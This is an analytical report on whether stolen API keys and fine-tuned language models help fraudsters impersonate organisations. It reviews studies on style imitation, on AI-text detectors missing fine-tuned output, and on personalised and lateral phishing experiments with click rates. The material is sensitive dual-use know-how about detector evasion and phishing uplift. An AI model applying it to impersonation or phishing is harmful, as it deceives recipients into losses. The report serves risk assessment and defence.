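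A spending cap limits how much a thief can spend at the victim's expense. Many providers bill after use, so without a cap the library might not notice a theft for weeks. A cap of $500 a month would deter a reseller, but it would still have covered all 10,000 letters in the earlier example if the library had spent nothing itself that month. If reaching the cap cuts off service, a thief who uses it up also stops the library's real notices.

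Alerts can catch a theft before the thief reaches the spending limit, but only if somebody reads them. Morin argues that security staff as well as accountants should examine any sudden rise in spending. A cost alert is likely to miss a careful impostor using a tuned model, so the library would do better to watch for requests from unfamiliar addresses or at hours when its own software is idle. Unit 42 warns that an intruder with a privileged account can remove spending limits and turn off alerts and logs, so accounts that can change those settings need stronger protection than others.

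Providers can search published code for their own keys and revoke them automatically, without waiting for the customer. Revocation ends the thief's access to the account, including any tuned model, but does not affect letters the thief has already written. It also breaks the customer's own software until somebody installs a new key. The search misses keys that criminals steal from private computers and never publish. Some evidence suggests that revocation hurts resellers. Heaton reports that the $60 service admitted to outages, which Google attributes to victims noticing the thefts and cancelling their keys. Microsoft's experience with Storm-2139 suggests that revocation has limits, since several more keys appeared after one was cancelled.

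Identity checks target a different part of the market, fake accounts. Azure customers must give an accurate name, location and contact details, and Microsoft sets eligibility rules for its OpenAI service. Checks like these make it harder to register hundreds of accounts for their free credit, but weak ones can let through huge numbers of fake accounts. Microsoft says a group it calls Storm-1152 created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold tools for getting past identity checks. These were general accounts, which are much easier to open than vetted business accounts. After Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%.

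Kirk suggests requiring passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a user's device or password manager, and says Okta has not yet seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. A passkey makes mass registration harder but does not prove who a person is. Stricter identity checks would stop more fake customers but would not prevent the use of stolen keys, because a stolen key comes from a real customer who passed the checks. Stricter checks might also raise the price of stolen keys by making fake accounts harder to get.

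### Capability or cheap access?

For most impostors, a stolen key mainly adds cheap and anonymous access. It usually reaches the same models that anyone can pay to use, so the writing is no better. Sellers compete on price, and Unit 42 found that many buyers are developers, which suggests that the ordinary customer wants a discount. A fraudster saves little money on a batch of letters, so anonymity is probably the larger benefit. A locally run open-weight model offers similar privacy without involving a thief or a reseller, but takes more skill to set up.

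A stolen or resold API key gives an attacker new capability if the provider has barred them, or if the account contains the target organisation's own fine-tuned model or documents. The second case could help an attacker substantially, because even a skilled impostor with a good prompt may lack the private letters and records that the organisation has stored there. For that, the attacker would need to steal the organisation's own key, and a random one from a reseller would not help.

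## How well can a model copy a particular writer or organisation?

Researchers have mostly tested style imitation on individuals, such as novelists, bloggers, office workers and social media users. Their experiments still help show how much fine-tuning adds over pasting examples into a prompt, but the results conflict. In one large study, fine-tuning turned a weak imitation into one that experts preferred to the work of trained human writers, while in another it made no consistent difference.

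### Fifty novelists

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how well people and models could imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The people were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, and the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. For each author, three of the writers and all three models wrote a passage of up to 450 words. They all received the same brief, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should contain.

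The team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 of the authors, all living, using the author's complete works except for one passage. Each tuned model then wrote its own version of that passage.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. In one task they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. In another they saw only the two imitations and chose the better-written one. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The team also recruited 516 college-educated general readers online, and the two groups made 10,920 judgments in total.

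| How often readers chose the AI passage | Prompted models (lowest to highest) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on style | 17–38% | 74% |
| General readers, on style | 46–54% | 80% |
| Experts, on quality | 19–43% | 58% |
| General readers, on quality | 50–62% | 70% |

The paper gives its main results as odds ratios, and the experts' ratio for style rose from 0.16 to 8.16. It would be easy to conclude that experts chose the tuned model's passage eight times as often as the human one, but they chose it about three times as often. If the chance of choosing the AI passage is 0.74, the odds in its favour are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. The odds in favour of the human passage are the same fraction upside down. The odds ratio divides one by the other, which squares the fraction:

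$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.74/0.26}{0.26/0.74} = \left(\frac{0.74}{0.26}\right)^2 \approx 8.1$$

The small difference from 8.16 comes from rounding. A ratio of 1 would mean an even split. By the same arithmetic, the ratio of 0.16 means experts chose the prompted models' passages about 29% of the time, and the ratio of 16.65 means general readers chose the tuned model's passages 80% of the time.

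These percentages compare the tuned model with human imitators, not with the authors, so they don't show that anyone would have mistaken its passage for Atwood's own writing. The comparison is still useful for judging uplift, though it was a little unfair to the humans, whose brief had 20 excerpts, while the tuned model had learned from every book.

The fine-tuning result is based on only 30 AI passages, one per author. The team also used GPT-4o to correct grammar and inconsistencies in the tuned models' output, and regenerated passages that copied the original or left out required content. Even so, fine-tuning typically raised the AI's share of the style choices for these authors by 34 percentage points. The tuned model won more than half of the style comparisons for every author except Tony Tulathimutte, an American writer with two books, for whom it won 18%.

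Training a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for the same length, although their text would not have needed the same editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the amount of training text and the quality of the imitation, but their smallest collection had about 900,000 tokens. A library with 300 old notices of 200 words each has perhaps 80,000 tokens, so the study can't show whether that would be enough.

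### What ordinary readers noticed

General readers split almost evenly on whether a trained writer or an untuned model from 2024, given only a prompt, better imitated a novelist's style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 lay judges and examines the reasons people gave. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

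Someone opening a letter from the council reads it more like a lay judge than a novelist. The lay judges strongly favoured the tuned model, but they could compare its output with the author's original, and few people have an old council letter beside them when they read a new one.

### Software detection after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the passages through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages, 3% of the tuned model's and none of the human ones. GPTZero, a rival program, flagged 91% of the prompted models' passages and none of the tuned model's.

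Detectors of this kind look for habits that many models share, such as frequent use of clichés, which the experts also disliked. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a passage's detection score and the experts' preferences. Afterwards they accounted for about 1%, too little to distinguish from zero. The tuned models had apparently lost some of these habits, so it is unsurprising that the detector missed their text.

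### One-sentence replies on social media

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) reported a much less impressive result in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They asked nine open-weight models to write one-sentence replies imitating particular users on X and Reddit's politics forum, and groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. Eight were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, and the ninth had 70 billion.

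The team gave the models more help in stages. They began with a plain request, then added a description of the user, ten of the user's earlier replies, and related posts found by retrieval, and finally fine-tuned the models. At each stage they trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to separate the model's replies from an equal number of human ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

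When the models were given only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. The best combination of methods usually lowered this to 75–85%. When the team also generated 20 replies to each post and kept the most human-looking one, accuracy fell to 70–80%, the paper's main result.

Most of the improvement came from prompting. Adding the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and retrieval lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning helped some models already trained to follow instructions, but it made several models without that training easier to detect.

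Emotional tone still reliably distinguished the models' replies from real ones, because people on social media are often rude or upset and the models did not match this well. Replies that were harder to detect also tended to differ more in meaning from what the user had actually written. The models had to guess what the user would want to say, so this difference in meaning matters less for impersonation, where the impostor decides the content.

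### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, software easily recognised text from models that had only a prompt. Their results conflict on whether fine-tuning prevents this, and the studies differ in so many ways that no single cause of the conflict is certain.

Model size might explain the difference, because GPT-4o is probably much larger than the small models in the social media study. But Pagan and colleagues found that their 70-billion-weight model did no better than the small ones. Size may matter at a larger scale, or only in combination with better training data. Neither team tested this by tuning large and small models on the same writer's work.

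Length explains even less. Classifiers identified the social media models' output, even though it should have been harder to detect because a single sentence gives a classifier little to work with.

The training data probably matters more. Each tuned copy of GPT-4o was trained on at least 900,000 tokens of one author's writing. Pagan and colleagues appear to have tuned each model on all the users' replies together. That would teach it how people write on a platform such as X, but not how one person does, so the prompt would still have to supply the individual style. Fine-tuning also came last, after examples and retrieval had already made most of the easy improvements.

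Genre could also explain some of the gap, because a novelist's published prose is polished and fairly consistent, while replies to strangers about politics vary with the writer's mood.

The most important difference may be in the detectors. Pangram is a general-purpose program that was not trained specifically on output from the models tuned to imitate novelists. The social media classifier was trained on output from the same models it had to detect, so it could learn each model's patterns, including any that fine-tuning had introduced. If Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained a classifier on thousands of passages from their tuned models, it might have detected far more than 3%.

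A bank could seldom train a classifier to detect an impostor's letters, because it would need a large collection of letters it already knew came from the impostor's model. Even a classifier that was right 80% of the time would be awkward to use on real post. If 100 of 10,000 letters were fake and the classifier were equally accurate on fake and genuine ones, it would catch 80 fakes and wrongly flag 1,980 genuine letters.

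The two studies also measured different things. In the novelist study, readers judged whether a passage resembled a particular author's writing. The classifier in the other study was used only to detect whether a machine had written a reply, so a reply could sound exactly like the user and still be classified as machine-written.

### Emails judged by people who know the writer

Imitating someone's office email is closer to impersonation than imitating novels or political arguments. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that runs on the user's own computer and writes emails in the user's style. It is one of the two projects that Iofinova and colleagues, from the same research group, cite in their warning about personalised models.

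The team used emails from five volunteers and four employees of Enron, the failed American energy company whose emails a regulator made public. Six of the nine collections were mostly business email. The team fine-tuned small open-weight models on each person's emails and compared them with the same models using prompts and retrieval.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The team measured style with MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a set of generated texts becomes more like a set of real ones. Each fine-tuned model scored between 0.6 and 1 against emails by the person whose writing it was trained on, and close to 0 against everyone else's. The models had therefore learned individual styles, not just how to write office email.

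The models trained on emails needed far less text than the models trained on novelists' work. A model trained on about 75 to 100 emails had about as much word overlap with the real messages as one trained on the full collection, although the style score took longer to level off.

The researchers then tested the models on people who knew the writers. In one trial, participants read emails from four models and had to say which model wrote each one. Two of the models imitated people the participants knew, one imitated an Enron employee, and one had no fine-tuning. Participants identified the emails imitating their acquaintances about 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In many of the mistakes, they mixed up the two acquaintances.

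In another trial, people rated emails as either believable or suspicious, knowing that a computer had written some of them.

| Source of the email | Rated suspicious |
|---|---|
| The real person | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Model tuned on most of the person's emails | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Model tuned on 75 emails | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Same model without fine-tuning | 16 of 25 (64%) |

With 25 emails in each group, one changed vote moves a result by four points, so the first three rows are practically tied, but this doesn't prove that the tuned models were as convincing as the real writers. The gap between tuned and untuned models is less likely to be due to chance. Although the raters were more suspicious than most people are when they open their email, they accepted about seven in ten of the tuned models' messages.

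The trial does not compare the fine-tuned model with a strong model given a good prompt, which is the comparison that matters most for uplift. The untuned model in the table was small, and the paper does not describe giving it examples of the person's emails for this trial. Nicolicioiu and colleagues separately gave GPT-4o the entire email history of two people, and its style score was close to zero.

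This suggests that examples alone were not enough in 2024, even for a much stronger model. But MAUVE compares whole sets of texts, so a small habit repeated in every message, such as an overlong greeting, could lower the score without making any one email suspicious. No acquaintance rated the GPT-4o emails, so the paper doesn't show how many people they would have fooled.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

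OpenAI justified ending fine-tuning by arguing that newer models follow instructions well enough that most customers don't need it. Research from 2026 suggests that instructions replace fine-tuning less well for copying a person's writing style than for following a format.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. They used prompts alone, reasoning that most wrongdoers would choose an easy method. The models imitated 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their consistent style.

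To judge the results, they used software that represents a text's style as a list of numbers and measures the distance between two texts. Two reviews by the same person were on average 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37. They counted an imitation as successful if it came within about 0.26 of the real author's work, the distance that best separated the two kinds of pair. Most of the models struggled to get that close. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the examples far more than the reviewers repeated themselves.

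In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) found an even wider gap with bloggers. He mainly tested one mid-sized open-weight model, Qwen 3, on 50 writers. He compared three ways of describing or showing a writer's style in the prompt with giving no style information. On a similarity scale where higher means more alike, posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 and posts by two different bloggers scored 0.626. The model's imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508, so by this measure they were less like the target blogger's writing than a random blogger's posts were.

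The prompts did change the model's style. When Sawant compared the model's posts with one another, the software could usually identify which ones had the same target, but all of them still sounded like the model. He suggests that matching the targets more closely probably requires training, although he did not test that.

These two studies are not fully independent, because both measure style with versions of the same software, LUAR, which was trained on Reddit posts. Neither study used human judges for this measure, and a program can detect patterns in common words and punctuation that no reader would notice.

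*HyperStyler* (2026) describes a system trained to rewrite text in an author's style. Human annotators compared the original and rewritten text and chose which better matched the author. The system scored 0.61 for style and GPT-5.4 scored 0.47, with little difference in how well they kept the meaning. Meta's much older Llama 3.1 scored 0.59, so a newer and more capable model is not necessarily a better mimic.

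Results also depend on how hard the user tries. Gupta and Ishihara cite Zeng and Nini (2026), who prompted GPT-4o and failed to fool programs that check who wrote a text. They also cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), who used more elaborate attacks with open models and fooled such programs up to 78% of the time. A failure with a simple prompt is therefore weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

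### Imitation without training

*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method intended to get the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights, which makes the distinction between fine-tuning and prompting less clear.

A model's token probabilities start out as raw scores, called logits, and fine-tuning shifts those scores. The new method estimates how training on a writer's examples would have changed them and adds that change directly:

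$$z' = z + \eta \sum_{s} M_s r_s$$

Here $z$ is the model's original list of scores and $z'$ is the corrected one. For each position $s$ in the writer's example text, $r_s$ is the difference between the token the writer used and the model's probabilities. $M_s$ estimates how much that error should affect the text the model is writing now, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. For the library, the correction would make "bring" more likely where the model predicts "return".

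The team tested the method on research paper titles, news headlines and rewritten tweets, using two models with about 8 billion weights each. On average it did slightly better than fine-tuning a separate model for each writer, and it also did better than putting examples in the prompt. For paper titles with one of the models, however, fine-tuning had the highest word overlap with the writer's real titles, at 0.461, compared with 0.440 for the new method and 0.372 for prompting. When the team compared computing requirements, the method performed nearly as well as fine-tuning with less than 7% of the computation.

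This result falls short of proving that anyone can now copy a voice with almost no resources. The outputs were very short, and the score rewarded using the same words as the writer, which depends on content as well as style. No readers judged whether the outputs sounded like the writer. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings while it runs. Ordinary customers of a hosted service don't get that access, so the method is mainly an option for open-weight models, which people can already fine-tune.

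Not having to train and store a separate model for each writer could help someone imitate many writers at once. It also weakens any safeguard that depends on detecting a training run.

### An early attempt to imitate news outlets

In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues described a model called Grover in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. Grover could generate an article to match a given headline, date, author's name and news outlet's web address. It had learned from articles labelled by outlet, so one model could imitate thousands of outlets without separate fine-tuning for each.

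The team paid readers to rate articles on a three-point scale. Readers rated Grover's mainstream news below real mainstream news, but they found its rewrites of articles from propaganda sites more trustworthy than the human-written originals, by 2.42 to 2.19. The researchers built Grover partly to study detection, and the best detector was a version of Grover itself, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best alternative. As with the social media classifier, knowing which model had produced the text helped detection.

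Of these experiments, Grover comes closest to testing organisational style, but the readers judged whether an article was coherent and trustworthy, not whether it sounded like the newspaper being imitated.

### From a person to an organisation

Several findings support the idea that organisations are easier to copy than people, but only indirectly, because none of the experiments described here compared a model's letters with genuine letters from a bank, council or similar body.

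Gupta and Ishihara found that, across all their models, the best predictor of a successful imitation was how consistent the example texts were with one another. Organisations work hard at consistency, using style guides, templates and managers who send drafts back, so a library's closure notices probably resemble each other more than one person's emails do.

Gupta and Ishihara also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), in which prompted models imitated writers of news articles and emails better than writers of blogs and forum posts. The models did better when the writing was more structured, and official letters are more structured than most emails.

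Organisations are also easier to imitate because they constantly reuse their own wording. When Gemini 3 Pro copied whole phrases from a reviewer, the researchers reasonably counted this as something other than style imitation, because individuals rarely repeat themselves word for word. But a genuine payment reminder may share nine sentences in ten with the previous one, so copying those sentences is the right way to write the next. A model needs only a prompt to do this, and a person can do it without a model.

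Iofinova and colleagues point out that the public writing of journalists and scientists is usually collaborative and heavily edited, which makes it a poor guide to how one person writes. Editing helps someone imitating an organisation, however, because the edited voice is the one they want to copy. Much of this edited writing is public, and a large organisation's website may already have been part of the model's pre-training data, though a small library's probably contributed very little.

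The traits that expose a model elsewhere may also go unnoticed in an official letter. A bank's payment reminder contains little of the anger that models failed to reproduce on social media, and readers don't expect it to avoid clichés. Many organisations also use AI for their own writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite research finding that, by late 2024, AI had helped with between 10% and 24% of the text in areas such as business communications, job listings and United Nations press statements. A letter that a detector correctly identifies as machine-written could therefore still be genuine.

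Regularity has a drawback for the impostor because it makes mistakes stand out. If every real notice uses the same formats for the date and reference number, a clerk may spot an error at once. An organisation's press releases, legal notices and replies to complaints may also have little in common, and a few examples of one will not teach a model the others.

A finance manager's note to a colleague is not public, and no editor has removed the manager's habits from it. The colleague may also have read hundreds of the manager's real notes. Imitating such internal messages is much closer to the email experiment, where fine-tuning made a clear difference, at least to a small model.

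A proper test would use genuine letters that the models had never seen. It would compare imitations by a fine-tuned model, a well-prompted current model and a skilled human writer, and ask staff and customers to pick out the fakes. Until somebody publishes such a test, the most reasonable estimate is that fine-tuning improves imitations of routine public letters only a little, and imitations of a particular employee's messages considerably more.

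## Do tailored messages deceive more people?

Imitating an organisation well helps a fraudster only if more people act on the message. The best evidence comes from experiments with phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link, give away a password or send money. In the largest experiment on personalised phishing, staff were nearly twice as likely to click when a model had tailored the message to them. Other experiments have varied who wrote the message or who seemed to have sent it. None of these experiments varied how closely the message matched an organisation's style, so they provide little evidence about what fine-tuning adds.

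### Tailoring to the recipient and imitating the sender

Tailoring an email to its recipient is different from imitating an organisation, and a fraudster can do either without the other. For example, a fraudster can mention the novel a library borrower has had since March in a clumsy email that doesn't follow the library's house style. A fraudster can also copy a library notice perfectly but begin it with "Dear borrower".

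Security researchers call tailored phishing "spear phishing". It requires information about the recipient, which might come from a website or a stolen record. Imitating the sender's style requires examples of the sender's writing, and fine-tuning a model on them might help.

A message can come from the right address without matching the sender's style, as when an intruder gets into a manager's email account and writes a badly worded request. Lateral phishing uses deceptive messages that come, or seem to come, from an account inside the recipient's organisation.

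### Personal details at a German university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested the effect of personal details in phishing messages. They ran the test on 7,741 staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of the university's regular security training. A web search for each person's email address found public information about 4,010 of them. The other 3,731 could receive only a generic message.

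For 3,310 of the people with public information, open-weight models summarised the search results and wrote an individual email. For another 100, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote the emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each person. The remaining 600 received a generic message, as did everyone without public information. About half of the generic messages were a human-written password-reset notice, and the rest were a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

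| Message | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per delivered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's headline click rates are 3.9% for generic messages, 10.0% for messages personalised by a model and 24.2% for messages personalised by a person. The 10.0% is slightly lower than the figure in the table because it is the number of clicks divided by all 3,310 messages sent, including those that never arrived.

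Dividing 10.0 by 3.9 gives about 2.6, yet the paper says that personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74. The larger number includes the emails that the human expert personalised:

$$\frac{(330+24)/(3177+99)}{(79+65)/(1918+1735)} = \frac{10.8\%}{3.9\%} \approx 2.74$$

Without the expert's emails, the ratio is 2.6, which better measures what the model achieved. But this still compares different groups, because most of the generic messages went to staff with no public information, and only 3.6% of those staff clicked. Among staff with public information, 32 of the 547 who received a generic message clicked, or 5.9%. The model's personalised emails had about 1.8 times that click rate. Because the generic messages to this group drew only 32 clicks, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.25 to 2.5.

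The messages also differed in subject. The generic ones asked staff to reset a password or fill in a survey, while the personalised ones mostly concerned academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, so some of the extra clicks may have come from a more attractive offer. The password notice also closely resembled messages from the university's earlier training, which staff may have learned to recognise. Including a generic conference invitation would have helped separate the effect of subject from that of personalisation.

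The team estimates that personalising the messages cost about $120 for all 4,010 people with public information, or three cents each, and took about 45 seconds of computing per email. The human expert needed nearly twelve hours for 100 emails.

A fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi with 14 billion parameters wrote the emails. Czybik and colleagues had found that small open models often produced badly structured emails, so they used low-rank adaptation to train this one on invented profiles and matching emails from GPT-4o. They wanted it to follow the task more reliably without changing its general use of language. None of the training examples came from a real organisation. The experiment did not measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the team did not send emails from an untuned version for comparison.

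### More information did not bring more clicks

The team split the people with public information into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile the model had written about them. The two kinds of generic message, combined, are the comparison for each group.

| Length of profile | Clicked on the model's personalised email | Clicked on a generic message |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
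| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

For people with long profiles, personalisation made almost no difference. Czybik and colleagues think the model paraphrased more when it had more material, which made the emails vaguer and less specific to the person. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the typical email to someone with a long profile reused 17% of the profile's words, compared with 18% in the other groups.

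Differences between the recipients may be a better explanation. People with long public profiles are probably often senior academics, who receive many unsolicited conference invitations. They could have learned to ignore these invitations while being no more careful than anyone else about a password notice, which would fit the figures in the table.

The human expert had the same information and the same invented senders as the model but got more than twice the model's click rate. With only 99 emails, the expert's true click rate could be from about 17% to 34%, which is still well above the model's. The expert may have been better at choosing which detail to mention. The models were also small, because the researchers assumed an attacker who avoids hosted services and because the university's privacy rules kept the data on local machines. In a small trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles, but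 the team did not test whether these led to more clicks.

### A message from the boss

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2025), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues tested lateral phishing on 9,129 employees of a large American university. They used three scenarios: a supervisor asked for information about professional development, a message from a university address offered glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse, and an unfamiliar colleague offered remote work.

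GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote one email per scenario from the same instructions. The researchers lightly edited the professional's emails so that both versions had the same sender, subject, amount of personal detail and urgency, but did not change their writing style. They did not fine-tune GPT-4.

| Scenario | Clicked: professional's email | Clicked: GPT-4's email | Entered data: professional's email | Entered data: GPT-4's email |
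|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

GPT-4 did clearly better with the eclipse email, and the two writers were about equal in the other scenarios. Across all the emails, 12.2% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's and 10.9% on the professional's. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant, but the difference falls just short of the usual threshold. Each writer produced only one email per scenario, so the experiment compares just six emails, and GPT-4's higher overall rate may be due to one good email about an eclipse.

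The scenario mattered far more than the writer. The supervisor's email drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer. The apparent sender was probably part of the reason, but the request also differed. Supervisors routinely ask about training, but it is odd for a stranger to offer a job to someone who already has one.

Part of the difference arose before anyone read the message. About 62% of recipients opened the supervisor's email and 51% opened the job offer, and the style of the main text cannot have affected that choice. The difference was larger among those who opened the emails, with 35% clicking in the supervisor's email and 9% in the job offer.

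The researchers sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| What influenced the decision | Average score |
|---|---|
| The email came from an internal address | 4.77 |
| Confidence in the sender's identity | 4.51 |
| Relevance to personal or professional interests | 4.35 |
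| Urgency | 3.43 |

All but one said they had checked something before responding. They commonly looked at the sender's address and the wording, and some looked for spelling mistakes. Checking the address or spelling would not have helped much here, because the address appeared to be internal and both writers could spell correctly. A model can spell correctly even without information about the university's style.

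These answers come from 7% of the people who fell for the emails, and nobody who ignored them was asked. All six emails also included some urgency, so the lower score does not show that urgency is ineffective. The emails were sometimes relevant by chance, because some people had discussed professional development with their supervisor that same day.

### Have models caught up with human experts?

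Two earlier experiments suggested that models were improving quickly. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, a 2023 experiment with 112 participants, GPT-4's emails achieved click rates of up to 44%, while emails by people trained in manipulation reached 79%, according to the summary by Czybik and colleagues. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found no gap between model-written and human-written emails.

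In one experiment, researchers divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote automatically, and 56% for Claude's emails with some human corrections. The researchers prompted the models and did not attempt fine-tuning. A journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same 101 participants, so it is not a replication.

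With about 25 people in a group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%. The tasks also differed. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, about a research project that would suit most students, while the model researched each person and wrote individual emails. Although the tie shows that a good email for a small group can work as well as a closely tailored one, it does not show that the experts and the model were equally good writers.

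The 54% cannot be compared directly with the 10% at Braunschweig either. Heiding and colleagues recruited people who had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" for a study, whereas Braunschweig's staff had just been warned about phishing.

The results show no clear trend. Human writers did better than models in 2023, the two were level in 2024, and a human expert did much better than small open models at Braunschweig. The models, writers and recipients were different each time. A current model might match the Braunschweig expert, but nobody has repeated that comparison with one.

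### Wrong details and the wrong tone

Personalisation can also give a fraudster away. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis from Milan, describes a system of prompted models that started with an email address, looked for the owner's social media profiles and wrote a message about one of the owner's interests. Eight of 28 recipients clicked, compared with one of 27 who received a generic message. Two people replied to correct the personalised email, one about a wrong name and the other about a wrong interest.

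The experiment was very small and did not assign people to the groups at random. The personalised messages went to students who had filled in a form and agreed to the use of their data. The generic ones were sent about three weeks later to students on a list from the university's IT department. The eightfold difference in clicks is therefore a poor estimate of the effect personalisation would have elsewhere.

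Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, studied people's reasons in more depth. They surveyed 180 American workers about simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o wrote using prompts alone. The workers all knew the emails were fake. At the lowest level of detail, the model was given only the recipient's workplace. Higher levels added the recipient's name and job title, then job responsibilities, and finally a co-worker's name and a shared project.

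The average rating for how convincing the emails were rose from 56.6 out of 100 at the lowest level to 64.3 at the highest, and the share of answers in which people said they would open the link rose from 32% to 43%. Among the remaining answers, the share in which people chose to report the email fell from 37% to 28%, and more chose to delete it. If people behave this way at work, security staff could also receive fewer warnings about tailored messages.

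The closest evidence these experiments offer about style is the participants' comments. Participants mentioned tone and wording in 325 of 701 explanations, as often as they mentioned personal relevance. Some found a casual email convincing because their office is casual. Others were suspicious of flattery, stock phrases or a tone too formal for their colleagues. Of the comments about style, 152 were favourable and 174 were unfavourable.

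This is only indirect evidence that matching a workplace's tone helps deceive people. GPT-4o had no examples of how each workplace wrote, so a good match was largely luck. The participants had also been asked to explain what made the emails convincing or unconvincing, which people don't normally do when reading email.

Some problems lay in the means of communication rather than the writing. Of 62 comments about the means of communication, 58 were unfavourable, often because a real request would have come by telephone or through a workplace chat program. A fine-tuned model could reproduce a manager's style perfectly and still send an email about something the manager always discusses by phone.

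### Was style ever the thing being tested?

Each experiment changed something other than the match between a message and an organisation's usual writing.

| Experiment | Main comparison | Did the team fine-tune a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised and generic messages | Yes, on invented emails, to improve their structure |
| Bethany and colleagues | GPT-4 and a professional writer, in three scenarios | No |
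| Heiding and colleagues | Spam, expert emails and a model's tailored emails | No |
| Maroni | Personalised and generic messages | No |
| Francia and colleagues | Four amounts of workplace detail | No |

Czybik and colleagues also mention a 2025 master's thesis by Nathan Sniegowski at Marquette University, which tested fine-tuned models in a campaign with 23,743 recipients. They say it found that the output often seemed more credible because it was relevant and polished. But they class it as a study of generic phishing and do not report a comparison between a tuned model and the same model with a good prompt.

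Some evidence suggests that style matters. Francia's participants disliked emails that sounded wrong for their workplace, and in the earlier email experiment, people who knew a writer were much less suspicious of a model tuned on that person's messages than of the same model without tuning. But in Bethany and colleagues' experiment, more than a fifth of recipients clicked on an email that seemed to come from their supervisor, although neither writer had been asked to copy a particular supervisor's style. Competent office prose may be enough to deceive some recipients when the address looks right. To deceive more, a closer imitation would have to persuade people who didn't click, and many of them may have ignored the email for reasons unrelated to style.

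Style could matter more when the address looks unfamiliar or the recipient has corresponded with the supposed sender for years. It could also matter over a long exchange, where the recipient has more chances to notice odd writing. These experiments tested single emails, so they provide no evidence about long exchanges.

### What a click does and does not measure

Researchers count clicks because they are easy to record and harmless to the recipient, but a click is only an early step towards a loss. In Bethany's experiment, 463 of the 1,052 people who clicked (44%) went on to enter data. About half of those who clicked on the supervisor's email entered data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer. Counting only clicks would therefore have understated the difference between the two emails.

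Even entering a password does not always lead to a loss, because the organisation may require a second proof of identity or notice the intrusion. Other frauds, such as sending a false invoice in a supplier's name, involve no link. The useful measure for a false invoice is whether anybody pays it, and a phishing test with a link does little to measure that.

Maroni found four automated visits to the links in her emails, apparently from security tools rather than recipients, and excluded them from her results. The generic group had only one genuine click, so counting one more by mistake would have doubled its click rate.

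Click rates also depend heavily on the subject of the message. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) cites a field experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which the average click rate was 13.3%, but a threat about course registration reached 37.3%, about 2.8 times the average. This is a bigger difference than the model's personalisation made at Braunschweig. Attackers may therefore gain more from choosing a better pretext than from training a model to write better.

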